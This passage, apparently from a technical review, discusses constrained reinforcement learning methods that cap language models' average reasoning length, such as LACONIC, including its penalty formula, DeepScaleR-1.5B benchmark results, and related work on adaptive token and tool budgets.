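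*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the average response length $L$ to a budget of $B$ tokens. The limit applies to the average so that responses to hard mathematics problems can be longer than responses to simple arithmetic. *Leash* (2025) starts with a length limit on every response, then relaxes it to a limit on the average because that is easier to optimise. Safe RLHF relaxes its harm limit in the same way.

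An average limit can still give hard questions too few tokens. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Increasing the tokens from 500 to 1,000 on an easy question raises accuracy from 70% to 95%, while increasing them from 1,000 to 6,000 on a hard question raises it from 10% to 30%. Accuracy therefore rises by 50 percentage points per 1,000 extra tokens on easy questions, but by only 4 on hard ones. With an average budget of 2,000 tokens, the policy with the highest average accuracy gives every easy question 1,000 tokens, 40% of the hard questions 6,000, and the remaining hard questions 1,000. Accuracy on hard questions is then 18% instead of 30%. If users value correct answers to hard questions more, the designer has to include that in the reward.

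LACONIC's training rule puts further pressure on long answers. A charge proportional to length drove responses to become extremely short, so Liu and colleagues charge only for tokens above the budget:

$$r-\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\frac{L-B}{B}\Big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\min\Big(\Lambda,\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\bar L/B-1)\big)\Big).$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\bar L$ is the average length in the batch. The penalty now gives no incentive to shorten easy answers below the budget and falls entirely on long answers, many of them to hard questions. The ceiling Λ limits how large the penalty can get. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, Λ is 1, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores zero, no worse than a short wrong one. The theorem bounds the reward lost through this penalty by $B/L_{\max}$, which is 50 percentage points of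 accuracy here, though Liu and colleagues call the bound conservative.

### Which questions lose accuracy

The tests used DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, with a budget of 2,000 tokens.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.75% | 34.79% | 8,140 | 3,976 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.94% | 48.96% | 5,410 | 2,448 |
| Minerva | 27.62% | 31.76% | 4,134 | 1,869 |
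| MATH | 85.92% | 85.61% | 3,019 | 1,556 |

Accuracy fell by three to four points on the two sets of competition problems, barely changed on MATH and rose on Minerva. These results fit the idea that hard questions suffer most, but the multiplier may not be the cause. Ordinary training without a length penalty lowered accuracy on AIME even further, to 29.58%. AIME also has only 30 questions, so four points is about one question. The model shortened its answers by roughly half on every test, and still used more tokens on the competition problems than on the others.

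The average across the four tests was 2,462 tokens, above the budget of 2,000. As with harm, the limit applied to the training questions, so the average can exceed it on a harder mix of questions.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, suggest that shortening answers may do little harm to accuracy on the hardest questions. They sorted mathematics questions by how often Qwen3 models solved them. On questions solved 25% of the time or less, accuracy was low whatever the length of the answer. Length mattered most on questions solved more than 25% and up to 75% of the time, where accuracy peaked near the average length of correct answers and fell when answers were much shorter or longer. After training with a fixed length penalty, the models gave shorter and more accurate answers to many questions in the lower half of that group.

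This weakens but does not refute the claim that a token limit mainly harms the hardest questions. The analysis covers only answers that the models already tended to write, so a question that needs ten times as many tokens as those answers use would look insensitive to length. In another run with a fixed penalty, answers got shorter at first and then longer again, mostly because wrong answers grew. A multiplier would rise in response, but it is unclear whether that would correct the growth or make it worse.

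Training can also adapt answer length to the question. He and colleagues compare the shorter and longer halves of a model's sampled answers to each question, then reward the length that produced more accurate answers. *e1* (2025) reports a learned control that gives about 20% of the tokens to the easier half of problems. In *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), a fixed penalty on the length of correct answers was the least efficient method on challenging tests.

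*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) uses a minimum level of performance as the constraint and minimises length. If that minimum applies to average accuracy, good results on easy questions can make up for failures on hard ones.

Two recent papers on agents that pay for searches and other tools set a hard budget for each task instead of using a multiplier on average spending. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives each tool call a price, and *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) adds the remaining tool calls and tokens to the state. This form of state augmentation prevents one task from overspending because another spent less. But if every task gets ten searches, the eight left over from an easy task that needs two cannot be used for a hard task that needs fifteen.
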